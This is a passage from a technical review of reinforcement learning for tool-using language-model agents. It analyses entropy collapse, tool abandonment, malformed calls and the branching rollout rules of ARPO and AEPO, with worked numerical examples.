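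Policy entropy doesn't always keep falling. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided. They attribute the initial fall mainly to the agents learning the required format, because the share of valid actions rose quickly in the opening steps and soon levelled off. An agent that replaces many kinds of malformed call with a few valid ones loses entropy without losing any useful behaviour. Some of the fall that Wu and colleagues measured could be harmless for the same reason.

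To explain the later rises, Li, Im and Li point out that successful and failed trajectories look much alike in the model's internal representations. An update that makes a failed trajectory less likely therefore also makes similar successful ones less likely. In their derivation, the average log-probability of a group changes at a rate proportional to

Σ A_j c_j

where A_j is the advantage of trajectory j and c_j measures how closely its gradient aligns with those of the group as a whole. The sum turns negative when failed trajectories align with the group more strongly than successful ones do. Valid trajectories then lose probability, the distribution flattens and entropy rises. The attempts become more varied, which weakens the interference, and training concentrates on successful trajectories again until they are similar enough for the next rise.

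When entropy rose, agents repeated sentences more often and, in WebShop, selected product attributes that were not on the page, so the extra entropy was not useful exploration. Li, Im and Li added a loss term that pushes the representations of correct and incorrect trajectories apart. With this term, a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to 0% under GRPO reached 79.69%.

### Repetitive, missing and malformed calls

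As training goes on, an agent can keep calling tools but make increasingly similar attempts, stop calling tools, or produce calls that the software cannot run. These failures need different remedies, but policy entropy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

The agent trained by Wu and colleagues kept calling tools despite its low entropy. It used only the search engine on a set of factual questions, only Python on two sets of mathematics problems, and both on questions that needed both. Its average accuracy on the harder datasets was 60.6%, against 40.5% for the untrained model with the same tools. Matching tools to the type of question may simply be good judgement. Testing whether the agent had lost variety would require sampling many attempts at the same question and comparing their queries and programs. The fall in clusters that Guo and colleagues found is better evidence of lost variety,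 although their agent also made fewer calls after reinforcement learning, averaging 1.82 per question, down from 2.24.

A fall in the number of calls isn't always a failure either. In the experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, GRPO cut tool use by half or more in every model they tested, while average accuracy rose:

| Model and tasks | Calls after fine-tuning | Calls after GRPO | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after GRPO |
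|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and factual questions | 3.98 | 1.97 | 37.20 | 38.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics and factual questions | 5.42 | 2.02 | 31.74 | 36.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, web search | 5.65 | 1.77 | 9.06 | 9.43 |

The judge model rated only 14% of the fine-tuned Qwen3 agent's calls as useful, so GRPO may mostly have removed useless calls. The gain in accuracy on web search is too small to mean much. Abandoning a tool is a more serious problem, but it may not show up in accuracy. The image-cropping agents described earlier became more accurate even as they almost stopped using their tool.

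Malformed calls are a separate problem, because the agent may still be trying to use its tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent calls several functions over a conversation. Both models use reserved markers, called control tokens, to show where a tool call begins and ends and where a turn ends. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into valid calls, normal replies, replies polluted by stray or incomplete markers, and collapsed outputs with no content.

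Early in training, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls separate from normal replies. Then fragments of tool-call markers began to appear in its normal replies. Eventually, the model assigned most of the probability to a sequence that opened a tool call and immediately ended the turn. GRPO lowered Qwen2.5's average score from 3.5 to 0 and Qwen3's from 12.5 to 1.5.

Hao and colleagues argue that the models kept their underlying ability to use tools. They tested the collapsed Qwen2.5 model on a second benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. In the training format, it scored 0, while the original model scored 31.6. In an unfamiliar format, it scored 24.75, close to the original's 26.00. These results suggest that training damaged the model's ability to write calls in the training format but left its ability to choose them largely intact. The evidence covers only simple tasks, since both models scored 0 on the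 multi-turn questions in the unfamiliar format.

The most effective remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Whenever every attempt at a question failed, Hao and colleagues added its correct solution to the supervised data. This raised Qwen2.5 to 20.0 and Qwen3 to 23.25. With written critiques of the model's attempts added, Qwen2.5 scored 25.75 and Qwen3 scored 19.5. Fine-tuning only once, before reinforcement learning, was less dependable. Qwen2.5 reached 17.25, but Qwen3 scored 20 after fine-tuning and 0 after reinforcement learning. Putting correct solutions into the GRPO groups, or giving the model hints while it sampled, left both models at 1.5 or below.

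The remedy hurt performance in the unfamiliar format, where the two alternating methods scored only 8.75 and 12.00 on ACEBench, less than half the original model's score. Supervision had kept the calls well formed partly by tying the model to the syntax of its training data.

The Qwen3 results need some caution. Hao and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning mode during sampling by inserting an empty thinking block before each action, then removed that block when they computed the update. The update therefore scored tokens in a slightly different context from the one that produced them, which could itself cause instability. Both models are also small, and the training set has only 300 questions.

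Entropy would be an unreliable sign of this failure. An agent that always emits the same empty call has almost no entropy, but Li, Im and Li saw agents misuse special tokens while entropy was rising. The share of calls that the software can parse is a more direct measure and takes almost no effort to record.

### Low entropy as a cause of tool abandonment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of low entropy on whether an agent stops using its tools. Such an experiment would vary only entropy between training runs, keep the data and rewards the same, and count the tool calls. The interventions by Cui and colleagues and in *UloRL* change entropy, but in single-turn training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) studies agents with tools and associates higher policy entropy with more efficient training and stronger reasoning, up to a level at which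 training becomes unstable. Those findings concern accuracy, but an agent can become more accurate while calling its tools less.

The two reward schemes of Li, Wang and colleagues come closest to a relevant test, although they targeted the change in entropy around each tool call and not the policy entropy of the whole run. Both reward calls that lower entropy, but they had opposite effects on how often the agent called tools. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.97 calls under plain GRPO. One scheme multiplies the score for the answer by the share of calls that lowered entropy, and an agent that makes no calls keeps its full score. The model averaged 1.64 calls under this scheme. The other scheme adds a bonus for each call that lowers entropy, and the model averaged 3.99. The number of calls seems to have depended on how each scheme rewarded them, even though both favoured lower entropy after a call.

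Agents may also abandon tools for reasons unrelated to entropy. As earlier sections described, training can wrongly penalise tool calls and good early turns, which can teach an agent to avoid tools while its entropy is still high.

Abandoning tools can also cause policy entropy to fall. If the agent in the opening example of this section stopped calling tools early in training, the 90 high-entropy tokens after its tool responses would disappear. Its policy entropy would drop from about 0.58 nats to 0.5 even if the rest of its text stayed the same. A chart of entropy and tool use falling together would look the same whichever one caused the other.

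Low entropy probably matters more once an agent has begun to avoid its tools. If the agent calls a tool in 30% of its attempts, only about 6% of groups of eight attempts will contain no calls, so training can still reinforce useful calls. If it calls a tool in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups will contain no calls, and few will provide the evidence needed to reverse the decline. The same problem arises when an agent calls a tool in 99% of its attempts but would do better without it.

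## Branching extra rollouts at uncertain tool steps

Using part of the sampling budget to restart from the middle of existing trajectories can give training more alternatives to compare. The software copies a trajectory up to a chosen point, and the model samples a new continuation from there. ARPO uses entropy to choose these points and considers only positions just after a tool response.

### A forerunner without tools

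*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mathematics problems that a model solves in a single response. Its method, FR3E, is adapted from Go-Explore, an older reinforcement learning method that returns to a promising state before exploring further. The model first writes a full solution. FR3E then computes the entropy at every token and picks the K positions where it is highest, and the model writes several new endings from each position. The share of those endings that reach the correct answer, V, estimates how promising the solution was at that point.

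FR3E also uses V in the update. It multiplies the advantages of the endings from position j by

exp( V_(j−1) − V_j )

The factor is 0.78 if the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5 between two positions, and 1.28 if it falls by the same amount. The update therefore puts more weight on endings that start just after the success rate fell.

Over eight mathematics benchmarks, FR3E averaged 57.3% with Qwen2.5-7B and 65.6% with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 54.3% and 62.5% for a strengthened version of GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the gap was 1.8 points. Policy entropy fell sharply at first under both methods, then stayed somewhat higher under FR3E. Zheng and colleagues caution that they could not match the computation used by the two methods, because a partial rollout uses a different amount from a full one. They also count it as a success that more questions had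 only correct attempts. This shows greater reliability, but such questions provide no training signal under GRPO.

Dong and colleagues list this work among the entropy studies that inspired ARPO. FR3E ranks positions after a solution is complete, so it always finds K places to branch. ARPO decides whether to branch while the trajectory is still running, so it needs a rule for how much uncertainty is enough to branch.

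### The ARPO procedure

ARPO has a budget of M trajectories per question. The agent starts N of them from the question (global sampling) and holds back the other M − N for branches. For each trajectory, the software records the entropy of the first k tokens as a baseline. After each tool response, the model generates k more tokens, and the software subtracts the baseline from their entropies, position by position. It adds up the differences and divides by V, which here stands for the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

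ΔH = (1/V) Σ (entropy after the response − entropy at the opening)

The change then enters a linear rule:

P = α + β ΔH

Here α is a base probability and β is the entropy weight. If P exceeds a threshold τ, the agent starts Z new continuations from that point. Otherwise, it continues the single trajectory. New continuations can also branch at later tool steps. Once there are M trajectories, branching stops and each one continues to its final answer. If all trajectories finish before the budget runs out, the agent uses the rest to start new trajectories from the question.

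For their 7-billion-parameter models, Dong and colleagues set M to 16, N to 8, α to 0.5, β to 0.2 and τ to 0.5. Their list of settings omits k and Z. The published algorithm also doesn't specify whether a branch keeps the k tokens generated for the measurement. If it does, every branch begins with the same tokens, even though the model was uncertain about them.

### One rollout with the reported settings

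Suppose the agent works on the perfume question with these settings, where k is 20, Z is 1 and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The entropy figures are invented. The agent starts eight trajectories. One answers from memory and seven run a search. In each, entropy over the first 20 tokens averages 0.40 nats.

In one trajectory, the retrieved passages name different singers as the one behind the perfume, and the average rises from 0.40 to 0.90 nats. The 20 differences add up to 10 nats. Dividing by 150,000 gives a ΔH of about 0.00007, so P is 0.500013. The agent branches because P exceeds 0.5. In another trajectory, a passage names Britney Spears at once, and the average rises only to 0.42 nats. P is 0.5000005, so the agent branches there too. In a third, the average falls to 0.30 nats and P is 0.499997, so the agent does not branch.

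If entropy rises in five of the seven searching trajectories, the agent has 13 trajectories after the first tool step. At the second step, the first three trajectories with any rise in entropy branch to fill the three remaining places. If no trajectory calls a tool again, the agent instead starts three new ones from the question.

With α equal to τ and β above zero, the rule depends only on whether ΔH is positive, so the size of the rise and the value of β don't matter. Moving the threshold would not help much. Entropy cannot exceed log V, about 11.9 nats per token, so the sum over 20 tokens is at most 238 nats and ΔH is at most 0.0016. So a threshold of 0.51 would prevent all branching, and one of 0.49 would cause branching after every tool response.

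The rule would probably also exclude few tool steps, because in the pilot study behind ARPO, entropy after tool responses was higher than at the start of a trajectory.

Yet Dong and colleagues report that the entropy weight affects performance. When they varied only this weight for Qwen2.5-7B, performance rose to a peak at 0.4 and was lower at 1.0. Their main experiments used 0.2. Under the published rule, all three weights would produce identical branches, so either the differences are noise between training runs or the experiments used a different rule.

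### The rule in the released code

The released code points to another rule. *LLM 中的强化学习*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of ARPO whose title means "Reinforcement learning in LLMs", quotes the part that handles rollouts. For each possible branch, the code draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and branches if

u − β ΔH ≤ branch probability

If the base branch probability is 0.5, the agent branches with probability 0.5 + β ΔH, limited to between 0 and 1. This random draw replaces the fixed threshold, which fits the paper's description of P as a sampling probability.

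The scale differs as well. The code computes entropy from the ten most likely tokens at each of the first 20 positions, adds up the results and divides by log V, where the paper has V. For a vocabulary of 150,000, that makes the change about 12,600 times larger. The entropy weight now has a real effect:

| Average change per token (nats) | Published rule, any positive weight | Code, weight 0.2 | Code, weight 0.4 | Code, weight 1.0 |
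|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | Branch | 67% | 84% | 100% |
| +0.02 | Branch | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| −0.10 | No branch | 47% | 43% | 33% |

A small weight on entropy leaves branching close to a coin toss, while a large one makes it nearly certain after any sizeable rise in entropy. This could explain why performance peaks at a moderate weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that relying too much on entropy reduces the diversity of the samples, and in the AEPO paper they also warn that it can lead to training collapse. A weight of zero would be a useful control because the agent would still branch, but at random. Only an improvement over that control would show that entropy itself helps.

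*LLM 中的强化学习* identifies another difference between the paper and the code, which may be the most important one. In the paper, entropy is measured in the tokens that follow a tool response, and branching happens there. The code measures entropy at the start of a turn, lets the model finish the turn and call a tool, inserts the response, and only then decides whether to branch, so the decision uses uncertainty from before the current response.

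At the first tool step, the only entropy available is that of the opening tokens, which is also the baseline. The change in entropy is therefore zero, so the agent branches with the base probability whatever the search returned. Uncertainty caused by the first tool response affects branching only after the second response.

By then the agent may already have made the choice it was unsure about. In the trajectory with conflicting passages about the perfume, the model hesitates between two singers, picks one and searches for her birthplace. The high entropy then makes a branch more likely, but the branch begins after the birthplace results arrive, so it keeps the choice of singer, the query and the passages. It can still take different next steps, including checking the other singer, but it does not resample the original choice.

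The early coin tosses also use up much of the budget. If all eight initial trajectories call a tool and each can gain one branch, about four branches appear at the first step. At the second step, roughly twelve trajectories are candidates for the remaining four branches, and the code considers them in list order. On these assumptions, entropy does not influence half of the branches and only partly influences the rest.

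The code quoted in the walkthrough has these properties, but the published experiments may have used a different version. If they used this one, ARPO's gains would be evidence that branching after tool responses helps, but only weak evidence that choosing the steps by entropy helps.

### Which choices a branch can vary

Even if the entropy signal were perfectly timed, a branch could change only what comes after a tool response, so it could never change the agent's first tool call. Decisions about whether to use a tool at all, which one to try first and what input to give it all come from the global samples, and ARPO may have only eight of these with the reported settings. If the agent opens with Python in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one trajectory does so is 81% with 16 independent trajectories and 57% with eight.

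ARPO also offers no protection once an agent has stopped calling tools. It branches only after tool responses, so without them every rollout in the budget starts from the question, as in GRPO.

Branching also doesn't necessarily produce more attempts at later decisions. Sixteen independent trajectories that all reach a second decision give 16 samples of it. ARPO also gives 16, but they start from eight different histories. ARPO can concentrate samples on uncertain histories if its branching rule is selective. It also gives training a cleaner comparison. Two branches have identical text until they split, so any difference in their rewards must come from something after that point, including randomness in later tool responses.

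### Credit for shared and separate tokens

The perfume example from the opening section shows how that comparison could help. Two attempts ran the same useful searches, but one answered "McComb, Mississippi" (advantage +1.73) and the other only "McComb" (−0.58). If one attempt had branched from the other after the second search, both trajectories would share the same query tokens, and the update could credit those tokens for the success as well as penalize them for the failure.

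(ARPO's own reward is less strict. It scores the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference, so "McComb" would earn about 0.67. A correct answer earns an extra 0.1 if the agent used both search and Python, and a badly formatted response earns −1. The 0-or-1 rewards keep the arithmetic simple.)

Dong and colleagues compare two ways to assign credit. One, hard advantage estimation, explicitly finds the branching point. It gives each branch's own tokens that branch's advantage, and gives tokens shared by several trajectories the average of those trajectories' advantages. In this example, the final answers would get +1.73 and −0.58, and the queries would get +0.58.

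Soft advantage estimation applies plain GRPO to all the trajectories, including the branches. The shared tokens appear twice in the objective, once with an advantage of +1.73 and once with −0.58, and their gradients combine. Dong and colleagues argue that this closely approximates the hard version, because a shared token has the same context, and so the same importance ratio, in both copies.

That is true if the branches have the same length. GRPO averages over the tokens within each trajectory, so a token in a short trajectory counts for more. As *LLM 中的强化学习* shows, the gradient on a shared token is proportional to

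A₁/L₁ + A₂/L₂

where L is the number of tokens the model generated in each trajectory. The hard version replaces both advantages with their average. If it keeps the same averaging over length, the two methods push each shared token as follows (in thousandths, leaving out factors common to both):

| Length of successful branch | Length of failed branch | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
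| 200 | 800 | +7.9 | +3.6 |
| 800 | 200 | −0.7 | +3.6 |

In the last row, the soft method makes the useful queries less likely, while the hard method makes them more likely. With these rewards, the sign changes once the successful branch is more than three times as long as the failed one. That could happen if the failed branch stops early and the successful one keeps searching until it finds the answer, which is persistence that training should encourage. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch, as Zheng and colleagues do in FR3E, would avoid the problem by making the length factors equal.

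Clipping also makes the soft and hard methods differ. Suppose earlier updates have raised a shared token's importance ratio to 1.3, and the limit is 1.2. Under the soft method, the successful copy no longer contributes to the gradient but the failed copy still does, so the update lowers the token's probability. Under the hard method, both copies have a positive advantage, so neither contributes. This can happen in ARPO because training splits each batch of 128 into mini-batches of 16.

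The longer derivation in the ARPO paper's appendix does not remove these differences. It rewrites the objective as a GRPO objective for the tokens after the branching point, plus a weighted difference between the parts before and after it. The weight is the length of the shared part divided by the length of the whole trajectory. This is an algebraic identity for a weighted average, and it still contains the lengths on which the approximation depends.

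The soft method became the default because it earned higher and more stable rewards during training. This difference is surprising if the two methods nearly coincide, as claimed, because nearly identical gradients should produce similar reward curves. Unequal lengths and clipping might explain it. *LLM 中的强化学习* also suggests that locating the branching points explicitly can introduce noise. The soft method is simpler, since the walkthrough's training script uses the standard GRPO advantage calculation and changes only the rollouts and the reward.

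### What the policy-gradient theorem covers

Dong and colleagues also support ARPO with what they call the Generalized Policy Gradient theorem. The ordinary policy gradient theorem treats each token as an action. Their version divides the output into K segments of any length and treats each segment as one "macro action":

∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log π(segment | everything before it) · A(segment) ]

The sum runs over the segments, and the expectation is over trajectories sampled from the policy. The result follows from the chain rule of probability. If a segment has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, its probability is 0.2, and the log of 0.2 is the sum of the two tokens' log probabilities. Grouping tokens into segments therefore does not change the gradient.

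The proof assumes that the next state is just the current text plus the model's output, which isn't true when a tool adds a response. This is harmless because the probability of a given response depends on the tool and the query, not on the model's weights, so it drops out of the gradient.

The theorem therefore allows training to give a whole tool step a single advantage, but it doesn't depend on entropy. It also holds if the segments end after every hundredth token, at random positions, or where the model is most certain. To justify ARPO's choice to branch at high-entropy tool steps, a theorem would have to show that new continuations from those steps improve the gradient estimate or uncover better behaviour more often than the same number of samples elsewhere.

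Branching also departs from the theorem's sampling assumption. Suppose half of an agent's trajectories show a rise in entropy, and each of these branches once. Eight initial trajectories gain four branches, and the agent samples four more trajectories from the question. On average, ten of the 16 trajectories then include a rise in entropy, compared with eight under independent sampling, so the group is no longer a fair sample from the policy. Giving less weight to trajectories that share a history could correct for this, but plain GRPO weights all 16 equally. The extra emphasis on uncertain situations may well help training, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it does, so this has to be tested by experiment.

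### How many trajectories to start from the question

In another test with Qwen2.5-7B, Dong and colleagues kept the budget at 16 and varied N. Performance improved up to N = 8, then dropped sharply at N = 16. They conclude that training needs a balance between global samples and branches.

At N = 16, no budget is left for branching, so ARPO with soft advantages becomes GRPO with 16 independent trajectories. The drop is therefore another comparison between ARPO and GRPO. It is evidence that some branching helps, but it can't show whether the benefit comes from using entropy to choose where to branch or from branching itself.

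At the other end, Dong and colleagues describe an initial size of 0 as a ratio of 1 to 15 between global samples and branches, which implies one initial trajectory. Every branch would then share the same first tool call, so a poor opening query could harm most of the group. The actual ratio can also differ, because any unused budget goes to new trajectories sampled from the question. If the agent rarely calls tools, most trajectories could be independent even at a small N.

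Performance also improved as the rollout budget M increased, which the ARPO paper interprets as a sign that the method scales well. The other settings were held constant, so a larger M raised both the total number of attempts and the share of the budget reserved for branches. GRPO may benefit from more attempts too, but this test varied the budget only for ARPO, so it doesn't show whether ARPO's advantage grows with the budget. The paper's description of these tests mentions no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how precisely they locate the best settings.

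### The claimed saving in computation

A branch reuses the text and tool results that come before it. Dong and colleagues use n for both the number of trajectories and the number of tokens in each, so independent sampling generates on the order of n² tokens. They state that ARPO reduces the computation for a rollout to between O(n log n) and O(n²), excluding the small amount needed to calculate entropy.

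The lower figure, on the order of n log n tokens, requires a tree in which the number of paths doubles each time the remaining length halves. One trajectory splits in two halfway through, each branch splits again at the three-quarter mark, and so on. Each level then generates n/2 tokens in total, and there are about log n levels.

ARPO's settings rule out such a tree. Half of the trajectories start from the question and generate all n of their tokens, so the total is at least n²/2. As long as N stays at a fixed fraction of M, the cost still grows as n². The saving is a constant factor, and its size depends on where the branches begin:

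| Position of the branches | Cost in full trajectories, out of 16 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through | 14 | 12.5% |
| Halfway | 12 | 25% |
| At the very end | 8 | 50% |

These figures assume that all eight reserved trajectories become branches and that all complete trajectories are the same length. A rule that usually triggers at the first tool step will be near the top of the table. Branching later saves more but leaves less of the trajectory to explore.

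The saving is also limited to the rollout. Under the soft method, the update processes 16 complete sequences, including every copy of a shared prefix. During the rollout, the code sends each branch's full text back to the inference software, which must recompute the prefix unless it has cached the earlier computations.

The same arithmetic applies to tool calls. If N is half of M, every complete trajectory contains two calls, and all the branches begin after the first tool response, 16 trajectories need 24 calls instead of 32, a reduction of 25%. Dong and colleagues report that ARPO used only half as many calls as GRPO during training, and they credit the rollout method. With the same ratio of N to M and an equal number of calls in every complete trajectory, branching could halve the calls only if no branch called a tool again. Part of the reduction probably had another cause, such as the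 agent learning to make fewer calls.

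## Preventing too many branches on a few trajectories

ARPO limits the number of branches per question but does not control how they are divided among trajectories. Before designing AEPO, Dong and colleagues examined this division by training an agent with ARPO on its default set of 1,000 questions, with a budget of eight branches per question.

Of all high-entropy tool steps, 56.5% came in runs of two or more, and the longest run had six. One to three trajectories received 93.4% of the branches. Dong and colleagues think these results are connected, because a trajectory with many uncertain steps in a row can keep branching until it uses up the budget. They call this problem "high-entropy rollout collapse".

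The figure for runs of high-entropy steps may reflect only how common such steps are. If 34% of tool steps had high entropy and occurred at random, about 56% of those steps would have a high-entropy neighbour (1 − 0.66²). The AEPO paper doesn't give the overall share, but entropy usually rose after a tool response in the ARPO pilot, so the share could well exceed a third.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the concentration of branches. Eight branches assigned at random to eight trajectories would fall on about five of them on average, and on three or fewer only 2% of the time. But some questions may have used fewer than eight branches. If a question has two branches, its branches can fall on at most two trajectories. Dong and colleagues do not report how many branches each question received.

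### How a first-come budget runs out

ARPO assigns branches first come, first served, so how they are spread across trajectories depends on the order in which the software processes the trajectories and on how many branches it starts at once.

Suppose eight trajectories share eight branches, and entropy rises after every tool response. Trajectory A calls a tool five times, B three times, and the other six once each.

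| Order of work | Branches per rise | Branches on A | Branches on B | Branches on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish one trajectory before starting the next | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Advance all trajectories one tool step at a time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Advance all trajectories one tool step at a time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only the first row matches Dong and colleagues' explanation. In the last row, the budget runs out at the first tool step, so stretches of high entropy have no effect.

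The ARPO code quoted in *LLM 中的强化学习* advances all unfinished trajectories together and considers them for branching in list order. The beam size limits how many branches each trajectory can start after a tool response. With a beam size of 2, the limit is one branch, so most trajectories get a chance to branch before any can do so repeatedly. A beam size of 5 raises the limit to four, and two trajectories near the top of the list could then use all the available branches. A lower limit per tool step would prevent this, but a penalty on consecutive branching would not.

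### Choosing the number of starting trajectories

AEPO changes the rollout in two ways. The first, called entropy pre-monitoring, decides how much of the budget to reserve for branches. The agent completes one trial trajectory, and the software compares the entropy at its start, H_root, with the average entropy after its tool responses, H_tool. The number of trajectories to start from the question is then

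m = k · σ( β (H_root − H_tool) )

where k is the total budget, β controls the sensitivity, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 when x is zero. The remaining k − m places go to branches.

With the reported settings of k = 16 and β = 0.2, the formula changes m very little. If the two entropies are equal, m is 8, the same as in ARPO. A gap of one nat changes it to about 7.2 or 8.8. Moving it to 4 or 12 would require a gap of 5.5 nats, nearly half the maximum possible entropy for a vocabulary of 150,000. Rounded to the nearest whole number, m would stay at 8 for any gap below about 0.63 nats. In the earlier perfume example with conflicting passages, entropy rose by only 0.50 nats, from 0.40 to 0.90, so the split would stay at eight and eight.

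The scale in ARPO's code helps only slightly, because it multiplies the gap by about 1.7. A difference of one nat per token would then give an m of 6.7 or 9.3.

The adjustment may also increase concentration. If entropy is usually higher after a tool response than at the start, m will usually be below 8, so the agent starts fewer trajectories and has more branches to distribute among them.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless attribute AEPO's lower tool use to pre-monitoring. They report that AEPO needed about half as many calls as GRPO and the methods that modify clipping, and fewer than ARPO. Changing m by one has too small an effect to explain this. In the earlier example with two calls per complete trajectory, an even split needed 24 calls. Reducing m to 7 would save one call, but the trial trajectory would add two because AEPO's published algorithm does not count it towards the 16. The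 agent probably learned to make fewer calls for some other reason.

### The information-gain argument

Dong and colleagues derive their formula from a simple model of how much information the samples provide:

information gain = m · I_root + (k − m) · I_tool

They assume that the information from the question, I_root, increases with the entropy after the question, H_root, and that the information from a tool response, I_tool, increases with the entropy after the response, H_tool. A larger H_root therefore favours more starting trajectories, and a larger H_tool favours more branches.

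But the model is linear in m, so its maximum always lies at one end of the range and it does not lead to a sigmoid. If H_root is 0.4 and H_tool is 0.9, the total is 10.4 at m = 8 and 14.4 at m = 0, where there would be no trajectories to branch from. The sigmoid keeps m away from the extremes, but the derivation does not justify this practical choice. A model in which repeated samples from the same point provide less and less new information could justify a mixture, but this one values every sample from a given point equally.

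It also undervalues starting new trajectories from the question. A new trajectory passes through its own tool steps, so it remains random after its opening tokens. By the chain rule, its total entropy is at least as large, on average, as that of a continuation from a tool response. If total entropy were the goal, independent trajectories would usually be better. The reasons to branch are that it takes less compute and allows a cleaner comparison between continuations with the same history.

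The argument is inspired by information bottleneck theory, which concerns how far one can compress a signal while preserving its information about a chosen target. For training, the natural target is the reward, but AEPO's formula does not include it. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed history, the information a continuation carries about its reward cannot exceed the continuation's entropy. Low entropy therefore limits how much the policy can learn from a branch, though a high-entropy branch may still carry no information about the reward.

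*TRACE* (2026) instead allocates the rollout budget according to expected differences in reward. It can sample from the original question or any later turn, and uses a predictor to find the points likely to produce both successes and failures. Two continuations from a point with a 50% success rate have a 50% chance of different outcomes, compared with 9.5% at a success rate of 95%. With the same budget, it achieved higher accuracy than uniform sampling on mathematics, multi-step questions and function calling.

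### A penalty for consecutive uncertain steps

AEPO's second change to the rollout targets runs of uncertain steps directly. It keeps ARPO's branching score but multiplies it by a penalty:

P = (α + γ ΔH)(1 − 0.2 l)

Here l is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches just before the current step, and γ is the entropy weight, written β in ARPO. The other terms and the threshold τ are the same as in ARPO.

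The table uses ARPO's settings of 0.5 for both α and τ, with an entropy weight of 0.2. The fourth column converts the required ΔH into an average rise per token on the scale used in ARPO's code, for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The last column applies the penalty to the random draw in that code instead of using a fixed threshold.

| l | Penalty factor | ΔH must exceed | Average rise per token (nats) | Chance of branching after a 0.5-nat rise, with a random draw |
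|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.37 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.75 | 2.23 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 5.96 | 13% |

At l = 5, the score is zero and the agent cannot branch.

The penalty's strictness depends on the scale of ΔH. On the scale used in the AEPO and ARPO papers, ΔH stays below about 0.0016, so one earlier branch prevents another until the run ends. On the code's scale, a second branch is quite possible, but a third needs a large rise in entropy. A fourth is almost impossible because the code computes entropy over only the ten most likely tokens, so it cannot exceed 2.30 nats. With a random draw, the penalty is much gentler.

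The full algorithm at the end of the paper also differs from the text, where l goes up as a trajectory keeps branching. In the algorithm, l goes up only when entropy rises and the agent does not branch. With α equal to τ, this can never happen, because any rise in entropy causes a branch while l is zero. So l would stay at zero, the penalty would never take effect, and branching would follow the same rule as in ARPO. The experiments showed a clear difference between the methods, so they probably used either the version in the text or a random draw.

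Even as described in the text, the penalty applies only to consecutive branches. A trajectory with high entropy at its first, third, fifth and seventh tool steps could branch at all four without a penalty. AEPO doesn't limit the total branches per trajectory, so it would not prevent branches from concentrating in this way.

### Evidence that the samples became more varied

Dong and colleagues tested the new rollout by comparing where ARPO and AEPO branched over ten rollout steps. Each method had eight starting trajectories and eight branches. ARPO typically branched from two or three trajectories, while AEPO branched from up to eight. This is the paper's clearest evidence that AEPO spreads branches across more trajectories, although eight is AEPO's maximum and the paper does not report an average.

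Because both methods had the same eight-and-eight split, pre-monitoring cannot explain the difference. The consecutive-branch penalty is the more likely cause, though Dong and colleagues credit both changes. The models may also have differed, since AEPO changes the policy update as well as the rollout. Applying both branching rules to the same saved model would remove that uncertainty.

They also compared the text of about 7,600 trajectories from 640 problems. Like Guo and colleagues, they clustered text embeddings with DBSCAN, here using the BGE-M3 embedding model. ARPO's trajectories formed 54 clusters and AEPO's formed 62.

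There are about ten problems per cluster (640 problems and 62 clusters), so the clusters probably reflect subject matter to a large extent, such as geometry or questions about films. If an agent found a second way to answer the perfume question, both attempts could still fall into a cluster about celebrities. Measuring exploration would require comparing attempts at the same problem.

Dong and colleagues also report that AEPO's clusters were tighter and further apart, which they take as a sign that sampling paths differ more clearly. But tighter clusters mean the trajectories within each one are more alike. DBSCAN joins points that lie within a set distance of one another, so one broad cluster could split into several small ones if trajectories on each topic became more uniform. The number of clusters could therefore rise even as variety within each topic fell.

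As with Guo and colleagues' clusters, differences in text may not match differences in tool calls. If the embedded text includes tool responses, slightly different queries that return different pages could also separate two trajectories that follow the same plan. Comparing the sequence of tools and the intent of each call across trajectories for the same question would give more direct evidence.

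The AEPO paper has no ablation that removes pre-monitoring or the branch penalty separately. Its accuracy comparisons between ARPO and AEPO also include the changes to the policy update, so they cannot show how much either part of the rollout contributes. Training with each part alone, with both and with neither, while keeping the same policy update, would measure their separate contributions.

### Other ways to distribute branches

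Concentrating branches on one trajectory can be better than spreading them evenly. Suppose only one of eight trajectories has reached a difficult decision, and each continuation from there has a 10% chance of trying the better option. With one extra branch at that point, the agent has a 19% chance of trying the option at least once. With all eight extra branches there, the chance is 61%. Concentration is wasteful when the other trajectories also have useful decisions to explore.

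*CARL* (2025) distributes continuations across states in proportion to the entropy of the agent's next action. It divides the number of continuations already sampled from each state by that entropy, then expands the state with the lowest result. A state with an entropy of 1.2 nats would therefore receive about three times as many continuations as one with 0.4 nats. This rule does not consider whether high-entropy states are consecutive. To limit crowding within a trajectory, *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) branches at the steps with the highest entropy but keeps branch points at least 64 tokens apart.

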